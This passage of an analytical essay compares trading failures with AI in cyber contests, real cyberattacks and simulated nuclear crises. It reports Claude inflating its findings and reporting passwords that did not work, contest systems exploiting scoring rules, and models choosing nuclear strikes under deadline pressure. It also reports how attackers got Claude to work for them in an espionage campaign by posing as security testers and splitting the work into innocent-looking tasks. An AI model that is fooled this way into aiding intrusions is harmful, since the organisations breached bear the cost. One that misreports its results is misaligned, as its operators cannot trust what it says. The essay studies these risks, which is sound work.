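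Payoffs are also partly a matter of fact, since anyone can count the dollars or tonnes in an account. But turning tonnes into a score requires a price that both sides accept, and in all three cases that agreement broke down. LME executives decided that $80,000 was not a meaningful price for nickel. Mango's software treated 44 cents as a valid price. Binance and its competitors disagreed about the value of a token meant to be worth a dollar. American stock exchanges mostly avoid this problem because regulators make them work from shared price data.

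Stable rules and a referee have to be created. The LME could cancel Elliott's trades because every member had to write the exchange's rules into its contracts with clients, legislation gave the exchange the power, and courts upheld the cancellation. A regulator then punished the exchange for its failings. Crypto venues had also published rules, but no single body oversaw all of them. Rules and oversight also need daily maintenance. The LME had price bands, a procedure for phoning senior managers at night and the authority to suspend trading, but for more than three hours none of these restrained the price, because the staff on duty had learned to treat the bands as an obstacle to genuine trades.

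## Cyber contests and real cyberattacks

The organisers of a hacking contest can create the conditions that make a financial exchange work by putting competitors on a closed network, limiting what each may do, and publishing a scoring formula. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, did this for autonomous hacking systems in 2016 and again, in a different form, in 2025. Nobody sets these conditions for attackers on the open internet, so comparing the two settings shows how much the machines' behaviour depends on them.

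### A tournament with a published score

DARPA held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. It was the first hacking tournament without human players. Seven autonomous systems competed for nearly $4 million in prizes. According to Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an archive of the event, they played 96 rounds in a little over nine hours, or just under six minutes per round.

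Each system ran its own copies of the same small network programs, called services, which it had never seen before. The organisers had planted flaws in the code that let an outsider misuse the programs. A system could attack its rivals' copies and replace its own with repaired versions, each called a *patch*.

Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain the scoring, which they helped design. For one service in one round, a system scored

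100 × availability × security × evaluation.

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and fell if a patch broke the service or slowed it down. Security was 2 if no rival broke into the service that round, and 1 if any did. Evaluation rose from 1 to 2 in proportion to how many of the six rivals the system broke into. The maximum was therefore 400 points, as Lunge Technology's *Scores as of this round* confirms. The table works through the scores of four of the seven systems for one service in one round.

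| System | What happened | Availability | Security | Evaluation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Broke into three rivals; its own copy held | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 300 |
| B | Did nothing; no rival broke in | 1 | 2 | 1 | 200 |
| C | Did nothing; a rival broke in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| D | Installed a patch | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

D scored zero because the organisers took a service offline for one round whenever its owner replaced it. They wanted to imitate the cost of downtime in a real business and to give rivals a chance to study the new version. Since the formula multiplies its terms, D would have scored zero on this service even if it had broken into all six rivals.

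### When leaving a flaw open paid

That lost round often made it better not to patch. If a patch always works, a system that patches before any attack loses one round's score, or 200 points. A system that waits loses 100 points in the round when a rival first breaks in and another 200 when it installs the patch, but nothing if no rival breaks in. Patching early is therefore better only if the chance of a break-in is above two-thirds. In the final, the competitors broke into only 20 of the 82 services. At that rate, a system that waited would lose about 73 points per service on average, compared with 200 for patching early.

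Some teams told the organisers that they had delayed patches because of the lost round. Others patched early. One system replaced all but three of its services, apparently whether or not anyone had attacked them. Price and colleagues conclude that several teams lost points by patching early.

The blogger fuzyll (2016) used the official data to calculate what a system that did nothing would have scored. It would have earned 258,500 points and come third, a place worth $750,000. The winner, Mayhem, scored 270,042, even though a technical problem meant it did nothing for about the last 30 rounds. In round 2, an idle system would have scored 2,600, while a system called Mechaphish scored 850, probably because it was replacing many services at once. The calculation may slightly overstate the idle system's score, because some attacks failed only after every rival had patched the flaw, and they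 might have worked on a system that never patched anything.

*Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) takes this as a warning that reducing security to one number can reward bad security. Fuzyll defends the design and attributes the result to the difficulty of the task and the immaturity of the systems. But the organisers had avoided the problem in the qualifying round by testing every entry against the planted flaws and giving zero to any that fixed none of them.

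The competitors also used the rules in ways the organisers had not intended. The organisers capped the number of attacks per round so that nobody could win by flooding a rival with traffic. One team's attacks undermined that aim by tying up the victim's processor after scoring, which could slow the victim's other services. Another team put a decoy flaw in its patches, and several rivals wasted attacks on it. As with Mango Markets, each step was permitted, and the advantage came from their combined effect. Unlike in that case, the organisers controlled the whole network, so no tactic could do damage outside it.

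### Language models join the contest

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge ran from 2023 to 2025. Competing AI systems had to find and fix flaws in real *open-source software*, which anyone may read and reuse. The organisers planted most of the flaws. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper, notes that the systems worked separately and did not attack each other, unlike those in DARPA's 2016 contest. The challenge therefore tested skill at finding and fixing flaws, but not at outwitting an opponent.

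*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied the contest using the finalists' code and the official records. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final in August 2025, where their systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. A patch earned up to 6 points, and an input that proved a flaw existed earned up to 2. Late or inaccurate submissions earned less, and a system that submitted nothing earned no points.

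All the finalists combined language models with conventional tools, mainly *fuzzers*, which run a program on huge numbers of varied inputs and record the ones that make it fail. Fuzzers are fast and need little computing power, but random variation rarely produces something as structured as a valid PDF file. A language model can read the code, work out what kind of input the program accepts, and give the fuzzer better starting inputs. In five of the seven systems, language models also looked for flaws and tried to prove them directly. To repair a flaw, a model wrote a patch, and ordinary software then checked that the program still compiled and that the input that had triggered the flaw no longer made it fail.

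Zhang and colleagues ran a fuzzer alone in laboratory conditions to see what the combination added. The fuzzer found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. The finalists found 22 that it missed, 15 of them in tasks where a system had to examine only a recent change to the code.

Of the 63 planted flaws, the finalists together found 54 (86 per cent) and patched 43 (68 per cent), according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. They also found real flaws that nobody had planted. *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*, from ARPA-H, the health research agency that co-organised the contest, reports 18 of these flaws and 11 patches, while Zhang and colleagues report 25 flaws and 12 patches.

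The teams spent about $359,000 in the final. DARPA puts the average cost at $152 per completed task, but a task could be as small as judging whether a report described a real flaw. Dividing the total by the 54 planted flaws gives about $6,600 per flaw. This figure includes the cost of patching and of several teams finding the same flaw. Neither figure includes the cost of building the systems.

Reliability affected the ranking more than anything else. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, against 219.4 for the runner-up, Trail of Bits. The second- and third-placed systems stopped scoring partway through, probably because one project filled up their disks. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system applying standard techniques reliably would have finished in the top three.

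The contest also showed that even organisers can't ensure that every patch that passes automatic tests is a good repair. Zhang and colleagues gave a general-purpose coding agent, Claude Code, proof of each flaw and asked it to write patches. Experts reviewed the patches that passed every automatic test and judged 38 per cent of them wrong. Some stopped the crash without removing its cause, and others changed what the program did. Among the patches from the two top-placed teams, the share judged wrong was between 16 and 21 per cent.

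### An espionage campaign run mostly by AI

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first detailed account of AI carrying out most of a real cyberattack. According to *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and confirmed a handful of break-ins.

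People chose the targets. Claude examined the targets' networks, looked for flaws, broke in, and sorted the stolen data by its value to the attackers. People had to give approval before Claude broke in or used stolen passwords, and they had to approve the final choice of data to take. Based on the speed, number and pattern of Claude's requests, Anthropic estimates that it did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

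In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. At the upper end of both ranges, the person took up 10 minutes out of 250, or 4 per cent. By Amdahl's law, removing the person would have made the operation only about 4 per cent faster, far less than the gain in high-frequency trading. The attackers therefore had little reason to give up control to save time. That could change if the AI became much faster. At 100 times the speed, its four hours would shrink to 2.4 minutes, and the person would take up about 80 per cent of the time. People would also become a bottleneck if the attackers wanted thousands of targets, since one operator can approve steps for only about 25 such operations at a time.

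The attackers also needed people to check Claude's results, because it often overstated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that did not work. Later models may need less checking.

Anthropic could see only how the group used Claude, and it has a commercial interest in how people view its models' abilities and its own vigilance. Its account is still the best available evidence of how attackers divided the work between themselves and AI in a real campaign. It fits the idea that people can leave individual actions to machines and keep the larger decisions for themselves, though here the people were the attackers.

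### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release to everyone. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so they could secure important software before attackers had a similar model. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

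Those numbers don't show how much of the gain came from the model. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, separates finding a flaw from *exploiting* it, which means turning it into a working attack. It combines the results of about 15 tests, which mostly measured exploitation, and puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, also found significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

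The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Twenty-one large organisations reported 262 per cent more serious flaws in May 2026 than their 2025 baseline, but Glasswing also offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, and that much extra searching with older models might have found many of the same flaws. After the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had searched their code with several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter.

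### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's search of open-source software had produced 37,966 *candidates*, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as all the flaws the model suspects before anyone has checked them. The company had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of those flaws, or about 12 per cent (Anthropic, 2026).

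A critical review gives a lower figure. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports on an analysis of Anthropic's public ledger by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. After removing duplicates and withdrawn entries, Garrity counted 5,276 flaws. The maintainers had fixed 217 and had received reports of another 4,866, and Anthropic had yet to report the remaining 193.

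Outsiders can't easily explain the difference between 629 and 217. Anthropic said in May that some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so the patches are hard to count. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) notes that Anthropic updates its ledger only occasionally. The software industry also usually allows 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and nearly two-thirds of the ledger's entries appeared after 8 September, so many maintainers may still be within that period. But even by Anthropic's figures, nearly nine out of ten reported flaws had no known patch.

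This gap concerns open-source projects, and companies do better with their own software. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, notes that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and fix in their own software. Companies using another Anthropic tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks because they were repairing their own code. Open-source projects often depend on volunteers, and some have asked Anthropic to slow down.

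Checking reports takes people too. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) said in October that the company had found over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities but reviewed only about 6,000. Anthropic now lets maintainers ask for a scan and check the results themselves. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports. Of the first 34 he examined, 19 described no real flaw and six described minor flaws.

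AI can also write patches, but not yet dependably. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models of 2026 to repair six difficult flaws. The models rarely closed every route to an attack without breaking something. These cases were unusually hard, but the errors resemble those that experts found in the patches from the AI Cyber Challenge.

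Leaving a flaw unfixed can also make sense outside a contest. VulnCheck traced 442 publicly recorded flaws to Anthropic and found evidence that attackers had used only two of them. A volunteer who expects attackers to ignore most flaws has good reason to fix the most dangerous ones first and leave many of the others. That reasoning depends on an estimate of how often attackers strike, which could soon be out of date because models like Mythos Preview make it easier to turn a flaw into an attack.

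### The four conditions without an organiser

Real cyberattacks lack the rules and fixed list of actions that a contest has. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, a system could attack only the listed services, and could attack each rival's copy of a service at most ten times per round. A real attacker chooses both the target and the method, which need not involve a flaw in the code. Nextgov's *DARPA unveils winners of AI challenge to boost critical infrastructure cybersecurity* (2025) describes "Jia Tan", a contributor who tried to hide a back door in XZ Utils, a small tool that many Linux systems include. The attack exploited a community's assumption that contributors mean well. A defensive system that only searches code for accidental mistakes could easily miss it.

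Real cyberattacks also have no referee who can halt both sides. Anthropic could ban the espionage group's accounts, much as a broker can refuse a customer's orders, but that could stop only the group's use of Claude. The attackers could look for another model, including one that runs on their own computers, where no company can switch it off. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) interprets a warning from the Five Eyes agencies (the cybersecurity authorities of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as an acceptance that such abilities can no longer be kept out of attackers' hands. If a government switched off every AI system it could reach, it would also take those systems away from defenders.

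Punishing an attacker requires identifying it. An exchange can trace every order to the member who sent it, but the victim of a cyberattack sees only what happened on its own network. Anthropic had records of what the attackers typed and still needed ten days to work out the extent of the campaign, which it made public about two months after detecting it. An attack that takes hours can therefore be over long before anyone identifies the attacker, and the evidence may not persuade a government that denies involvement.

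Attackers and defenders also have no common measure of the outcome. Anthropic's report on the espionage campaign gives no figure for the damage, and it is hard to see how anyone could calculate one. The victims still have their data, and their loss depends on what the thieves learn from it and do with it, perhaps years later. A criminal who holds data to ransom can count the proceeds as easily as a trader can, but the victim's loss also includes lost business and trust. Even the defenders' progress is in dispute, since Anthropic and VulnCheck count different numbers of patches.

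### Speed, limits and shared software

Some lessons from trading apply even without these conditions, most clearly the one about speed. At its busiest, the AI in the espionage campaign made several requests a second, far more than a person could supervise one by one. Defenders therefore need automatic responses, just as brokers need automatic checks. But speed helps attackers more than defenders. An attacker needs only one flaw and can use it within hours, while a defender has to write a patch, test it and get users to install it. Much of that delay comes from people, whereas a trading program only has to be faster than other programs.

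Hard limits also carry over from trading to cybersecurity, as long as an organisation applies them to its own systems. Suppose a company stores 500 gigabytes of customer records and lets each account copy no more than 1 gigabyte a day. An intruder with one stolen account would need 500 days to copy everything, however they broke in. With 50 stolen accounts they would need only 10 days, so the company should also cap the total copied each day across all accounts, as brokers cap total trading. Anthropic's advice to defenders follows the same principle, recommending measures such as a second proof of identity at login, which help even if a patch arrives late.

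These limits are more fragile than a broker's because an intruder may be able to change the software that enforces them, whereas a trader can't rewrite the broker's software by sending it an order. The limits therefore have to run on a separate system that the intruder can't easily reach. Harm is also harder to recognise in advance. In the espionage campaign, the attackers told Claude that they were security testers and split the work into tasks that each looked legitimate. A cap on how much data can leave a network still works in such a case because it doesn't depend on judging anyone's intentions, but it can't prevent the theft of something as small as a single page.

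The warning that systems can fail together also applies to cyberattacks, but partly for a different reason. In the flash crash, programs that were safe alone reacted to one another. Computers that run the same software can fail together without interacting, because they share its flaws. Suppose 1,000 companies each run different software, and each has a 1 per cent chance of a serious break-in this year. About ten will suffer one, and the number is very unlikely to reach 30. If all 1,000 depend on a single component with a 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw, the expected number is still ten, but there is a 1 per cent chance that attackers can get into all of them at once.

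This resembles the simulated market in which hundreds of agents ran on the same language model and sold on the same false headline. The worry is realistic, because Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security component in billions of devices, that would have let an attacker set up a convincing copy of a bank's website. The developers have since patched it. One repair to shared software can protect all its users, but only once they install it.

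### Broad ability and narrow goals

The systems of 2016 were specialised programs built for one kind of contest. By 2025 the best entries were still specialised, but they were built around general-purpose language models. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Mythos Preview as a general-purpose language model, yet the model outperforms earlier systems at exploiting flaws.

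General-purpose models have probably overtaken specialised tools at the parts of hacking that require reading and reasoning. Anthropic reports that language models' success rate on CyberGym, an academic test, rose from under 20 per cent of flaws at the start of 2025 to over 85 per cent in 2026. Specialised tools are still useful alongside the model. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a fuzzer alone found more than half of the planted flaws without using a language model. Trail of Bits, which came second, divided the tasks carefully and deliberately chose mid-priced models over the most powerful ones. Anthropic also gives Mythos Preview's users software that maps the code, divides up the search and sorts the results. Early users told Axios, in *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), that the results depend a good deal on how people direct and check the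 models. A fair comparison would give a general-purpose model and a specialised system the same budget and software, and none of these studies does that with the models of 2026.

A language model is far too slow to compete in high-frequency trading. In cyber contests, a software flaw can still be valuable after hours of searching, so a slow system that understands a lot of code has time to use its knowledge.

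All of this took broad ability but only narrow goals, which favours Drexler's side of the dispute over services and agents. People told Mythos Preview which code to search. In the espionage campaign, the attackers hid the operation's purpose from Claude, which could do its tasks without knowing it. But this is not very reassuring, because AI services can do plenty of harm by carrying out a state's espionage goals. The campaign's software also tracked its progress over several days and moved from one stage to the next, with a person approving only a few steps. Without those approvals, the arrangement as a whole would have pursued a lasting goal even though no single part had one.

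## Military crises and the idea of a flash war

A *flash war* is a conflict that automated systems would start or escalate by reacting to one another faster than people can intervene. The name comes from the flash crash of 2010. No flash war has happened, and the case for worrying about one is based on the comparison with trading and on doubts that anything could halt two armies the way an exchange halts its traders.

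### Automatic replies

The comparison goes back at least to April 2015, when Defense One published *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War*. The article describes a scenario in which two countries have cyber defences that automatically strike back at the source of an intrusion. Country A breaks into Country B's network to steal information. B's software attacks A's computers, A's software retaliates, and the exchange spreads to more networks before anyone has decided to fight.

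Paul Scharre developed the idea in a chapter on trading in *Army of None* (2018). Scharre is a former soldier who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. He treats the stock market as a preview of war at machine speed, because in both, machines compete in a complicated environment that none of their owners controls.

Both works illustrate the danger with a textbook on fly genetics that two sellers offered on Amazon in 2011. Once a day, one seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's. A few hours later, the other seller's program set its price at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Both prices therefore grew by a factor of about 1.268 each day. At that rate, a book that started at $100 would cost more than $23 million after 52 days. The actual price peaked at $23,698,655.93 before somebody noticed.

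Suppose that two armies' automatic defences each answer an attack with a fixed multiple of the shots they received. If A fires 1.3 shots for each one received and B fires 0.9, every full exchange multiplies the shooting by 1.17. If B fires only 0.7, the multiplier is 0.91 and the shooting dwindles. So one side can end the loop by limiting its own replies, without a treaty or outside enforcement, as long as its commanders accept taking more fire than they return. But B's engineers can't calculate the multiplier without knowing A's rule, which A will keep secret.

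Governments sometimes announce their rules for using force. In 2013 China flew a drone over the Senkaku Islands, which both China and Japan claim. Japan sent a fighter jet and later declared that it would shoot down drones that entered its territory. China answered that it would treat an attack on its drones as an act of war and strike back. The people carrying out these threats could have reconsidered, but automated patrols with the same instructions would not. Heather Roff, who studies the ethics of new technology, told Scharre that the real worry was networks of such systems. A patrol on the border between India and Pakistan might be allowed to escalate in self-defence and might pass that decision on to other machines.

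The record so far is fairly reassuring, since Pakistan, Israel, Syria and Turkey have all shot down drones over their territory without starting a wider war. Scharre suggests that this was partly because nobody disputed whose airspace it was, so other governments saw the response as reasonable. If so, the record is less reassuring about places like the Senkakus, where sovereignty is disputed.

### No time-out, but more time

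Scharre put the comparison to Bradford Tousley, who ran an office at DARPA. Tousley called it a "great analogy" but pointed out two differences. Circuit breakers limit the damage in stock markets, whereas "there's no 'time out' in the military". War is also much slower. High-frequency traders measure their moves in microseconds, but even a hypersonic missile might take 20 minutes to travel 700 miles, which should give people time to respond. Tousley made an exception for cyberspace and electronic warfare (the jamming and deception of radios and radars), where a bad event can happen in milliseconds.

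The lack of a time-out makes a flash war harder to contain, but the slowness of missiles makes one less likely. The point about speed is weaker than it looks. A single trade takes microseconds, but the 2010 crash took about 13 minutes from the start of the large sale to the exchange's pause. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, agents that made a decision only once every four minutes still caused a crash. The danger depends on whether anyone can understand the whole chain of reactions in time to break it. Distance also matters, because a missile at the speed in Tousley's example covers 35 miles in one minute, and hostile ships and border patrols are often closer than that.

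A few minutes can be enough for a person to recognise a false alarm. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would be far larger. He checked with the operators of ground radars, who saw nothing, and told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning. He was right. Sunlight on clouds had set off the alarm. But in 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* also had a few minutes, and they shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard.

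Machines already make some of these decisions. Scharre counted more than thirty countries with defensive weapons that can fire at incoming rockets and missiles on their own while a person supervises. If a fully autonomous weapon failed, he writes, only its range, endurance, sensors and ammunition would limit the damage. Ammunition is a crude limit. A drone that carries two missiles can fire no more than two, but a software fault is present in every copy, so a fleet of 500 such drones could fire 1,000 missiles by mistake.

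A flash war would also be harder to reverse than the 2010 flash crash. Share prices recovered within minutes in 2010 because the companies were worth about as much as before, and the exchanges cancelled the worst trades. A missile strike can't be undone, and the deaths it causes give the other side a new reason to fight. People might well continue a flash war even if machines controlled only its first few minutes.

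### Circuit breakers for the battlefield

In CNAS's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), Scharre again noted that battlefields have no fail-safe like those that halt trading in a stock. Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton have proposed such a fail-safe in *Preventing a flash war*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law. Brown commands an American infantry battalion, and Gould and Hamilton both worked in finance before moving to universities.

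They doubt that human oversight is enough. If an AI system warned that Russian tanks were crossing the Suwalki Gap, the strip of land that connects Poland to Lithuania, commanders would have only minutes to respond and would probably approve whatever the system recommended. Even a person who stayed calm could stop only one side.

Under their proposal, experts would design an "escalation metric" based on factors such as the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting and the variety of weapons in use. An arms treaty would then require every country to build a circuit breaker into its military AI. If the metric rose too quickly, autonomous weapons and AI systems that advise commanders would pause or scale back offensive action on all sides. Surveillance would continue so that commanders could see what was happening.

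Brown, Gould and Hamilton admit that a circuit breaker depends on central control, which combat lacks, and that a pause could favour an aggressor that achieves its aims without triggering it. They would design the metric to detect subtler aggression and allow defenders a proportionate response. They accept that defenders might still lose some ground if this keeps a skirmish from becoming a war.

The treaty is supposed to do the job of the exchange. The table compares the two.

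| What a halt needs | In a stock market | Between two armies |
|---|---|---|
| A measure both sides accept | Prices that every venue shares | Estimates of forces that each side tries to hide |
| A way to stop everyone together | Exchanges that refuse all orders | Separate software that each army controls |
| Punishment for carrying on | A regulator with legal powers | Pressure from other states, usually afterwards |
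| Little to lose by stopping | Traders keep what they own | An invader keeps what it has just taken |

Measurement problems alone could defeat the plan. Suppose the pause begins when either side's troops in a region increase by half within a day. A country with 20,000 soldiers there sends 12,000 more but conceals half of them. The true increase is 60 per cent, but only 30 per cent is visible, so the pause does not begin. Spreading the arrivals over a week would also avoid triggering it, much as the simulated price bands were not triggered by a crash that took four minutes instead of one.

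The pause would also do the most harm to the army that relies most on AI. An attacker with human crews could deliberately trigger the circuit breaker, perhaps with decoys, and then advance while the defender's drones sat idle.

The precedent cited for the treaty is the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. Its inspectors can count shells and watch a government destroy them, but a circuit breaker is software, and its owner could remove it soon after the inspectors left. Scharre notes that even the ban on chemical weapons did not stop the Syrian government from using them.

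The most basic problem is that each side has an incentive to keep fighting. In Defense One's example of two cyber defences, officials on each side may see what is happening and want to stop, but whoever stops first is exposed. The article calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing to fight, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped. This description is correct only if a side gains by attacking an opponent who has stopped. The invented numbers below show one side's payoff.

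| | The other side pauses | The other side fights on |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0 | −10 |
| **Fight on, with something to gain** | +4 | −6 |
| **Fight on, with nothing to gain** | −2 | −6 |

A commander with something to gain always does better by fighting on, and no promise or message changes that. If there is nothing to gain, the commander prefers to pause as long as the other side will too. If *p* is the probability that the other side pauses, pausing is worth −10(1 − *p*) and fighting on is worth −2*p* − 6(1 − *p*), so pausing is better when *p* is above two-thirds.

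A planned invasion belongs in the middle row, and a clash that neither government wanted belongs in the bottom one. A battlefield circuit breaker would fail against an aggressor, but it might work in a true flash war by making each side more confident that the other will stop. A commander under fire, however, may not know which is happening. A narrower agreement would require less trust. For example, two neighbours could agree that all their border drones will return to base after any exchange of fire.

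Brown, Gould and Hamilton suggest that the Pentagon begin by simulating escalation and testing possible safeguards. This is the most practical part of the proposal because it needs no treaty.

### Three language models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, simulated escalation between two fictional nuclear powers, each led by a language model. He used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

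On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once. They had 30 options, based on the *escalation ladder* of the strategist Herman Kahn, who described conflict as a climb from diplomatic protest to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only descriptions of the options, not the numbers the software used to keep score.

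| Score | Option |
|---|---|
| −95 | Complete surrender |
| 0 | Return to the starting positions |
| 100 | All-out conventional war |
| 125 | Nuclear signalling, such as an announcement that nuclear weapons are under consideration |
| 450 | Limited nuclear use, meaning a strike on a military target |
| 850 | Threat to destroy major cities |
| 1000 | Strategic nuclear war |

The side that chose the higher option generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Any action at 125 or above carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident, in which the software replaced the chosen action with an option one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew about it.

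Press reports have disagreed about what the study's 95 per cent figure refers to. Payne uses it for two results. In 95 per cent of games (20 of 21), at least one side took an action scored at 450 or above, which he calls tactical nuclear use. In 95 per cent of games, both sides engaged in at least nuclear signalling. The count of tactical use may include some games without a nuclear strike, because threats against cities score 850 or more. Strategic nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times, accidents escalated lesser nuclear actions by GPT-5.2.

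### Deadlines and threats

Nine of the games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and the other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of its eight games with deadlines. Counting the game against itself, it reached 450 or above in one of five open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. In one game, the side that held more territory on turn 15 would get a mining concession. GPT-5.2 was behind on that turn, reasoned that it would certainly lose without a nuclear strike, and won by launching one.

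GPT-5.2's opponents had come to expect restraint. In another game, Gemini predicted an all-out conventional attack on the turn when GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign. Danielsson and Uthemann warned of the same problem in finance, where firms trying to survive stop behaving as they usually do.

The deadline may not have been the only cause, because the scenario's story changed along with it. In one scenario with a deadline, the models were told that the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation", and in another they were told to consider all options. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

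Nuclear threats and strikes seldom made an opponent back down. The opponent de-escalated after 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions (125 or above) and 18 per cent of those at 450 or above. For the higher threshold, the paper's appendix also gives a different count of 4 cases in 28, or 14 per cent. Payne's summary, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), gives 25 per cent as the rate after tactical nuclear use, but in the paper that figure covers all nuclear-level actions. Conditional threats ("if you do this, I will do that") preceded de-escalation in 77 of 285 cases, or 27 per cent.

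Those rates don't prove that threats were useless, because the paper doesn't report how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them. If they did so on 10 per cent of turns, a rate of 25 per cent after threats would be a considerable success, but if they did so on 40 per cent, threats made matters worse.

The models also never chose any of the eight options that involved concessions, partly because the rules usually took territory from a side that chose a lower option than its opponent. Threats against cities also counted for much less until one side had used a nuclear weapon, so the scoring rewarded using one.

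### A crisis with a scoreboard

The simulation is a bounded contest, with a fixed list of options, software that applies the rules, and a score that decides the winner. Real leaders have options that the simulation lacks, such as exchanging one concession for another. In 1962 President Kennedy helped end the Cuban missile crisis by secretly agreeing to remove American missiles from Turkey. A model could also win the game with its country in ruins, an outcome that a sane leader would not consider a victory. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how likely nuclear war would be if real leaders took advice from AI.

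The change in GPT-5.2's behaviour matters more than the percentages, because one clear case refutes the assumption that a model restrained in one test will be restrained in another. The choice of opponent matters too. In a scenario about the loyalty of allies, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while a 16-turn game between Claude and Gemini reached threats against cities. An army that tested its system only against a copy of itself could easily miss the danger of escalation. The developers of all three models have since released newer ones, which may behave differently.

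In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay thinks such abstract games offer limited insight into real escalation. Keay's own simulations, which include a war over Taiwan in 2030, give a model military doctrine and historical cases and require it to weigh escalation against restraint. Over hundreds of runs, nuclear use was usually limited, and the most common endings were stalemates, pauses and bargaining. A model that has to consider restraint will probably choose it more often, so Keay's design affects the results just as Payne's does. But nuclear escalation came at a similar point in both studies. In Keay's runs, nuclear use tended to come when one side was about to lose the conventional war, and in Payne's, GPT-5.2 turned to nuclear weapons when a deadline made defeat certain.

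### What a competent enemy does

Neither study tests how much a better AI system would gain in a real war. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, expects the gains to be real but smaller than many people assume, because a competent enemy adapts. He starts from the game theory idea that an unpredictable opponent limits what intelligence can achieve.

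If an attacker can advance along either of two roads and the defender has enough troops to block only one, a defender who chooses by tossing a coin will leave the attacker's road open half the time, however well the attacker plans. A trading firm can accept near-even odds because it makes many bets. If it makes a million independent $1 bets, each with a 51 per cent chance of winning, it can expect a profit of $20,000, and luck will typically change that by only about $1,000. But a general fights only a few major battles, and one defeat may end the war.

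The coin toss protects the defender only if there are just two roads and the attacker can't find out how the coin landed. A more intelligent attacker might intercept the defender's orders or discover a third road. Weisiger discusses the German invasion of France in 1940, when the main attack came through the Ardennes while French and British forces moved into the Low Countries. The plan was a huge gamble because a quicker response could have cut off the German army. Weisiger concludes that an AI system could at best find the most promising gamble. But Germany's gamble defeated France in six weeks, so an advantage that rarely succeeds can still decide a war.

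Greater speed also invites countermeasures. As drones became more important in Ukraine, both sides invested in jamming, which cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and in netting, which physically stops the drone. Engineers responded with drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect, and with software that steers a drone without a pilot for the last part of its flight. Weisiger adds that heavy firepower quickly destroys any new system, so an army can exploit better AI only as fast as factories replace its equipment.

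This is very different from competition on an exchange, where a trader can't use a physical barrier such as a net to stop a rival's orders. Narrow systems compete in Ukraine only because people keep redesigning them as the enemy invents new countermeasures. Weisiger gives no figures for how well the countermeasures work, so the example is better evidence that advantages provoke a response than that the response cancels them.

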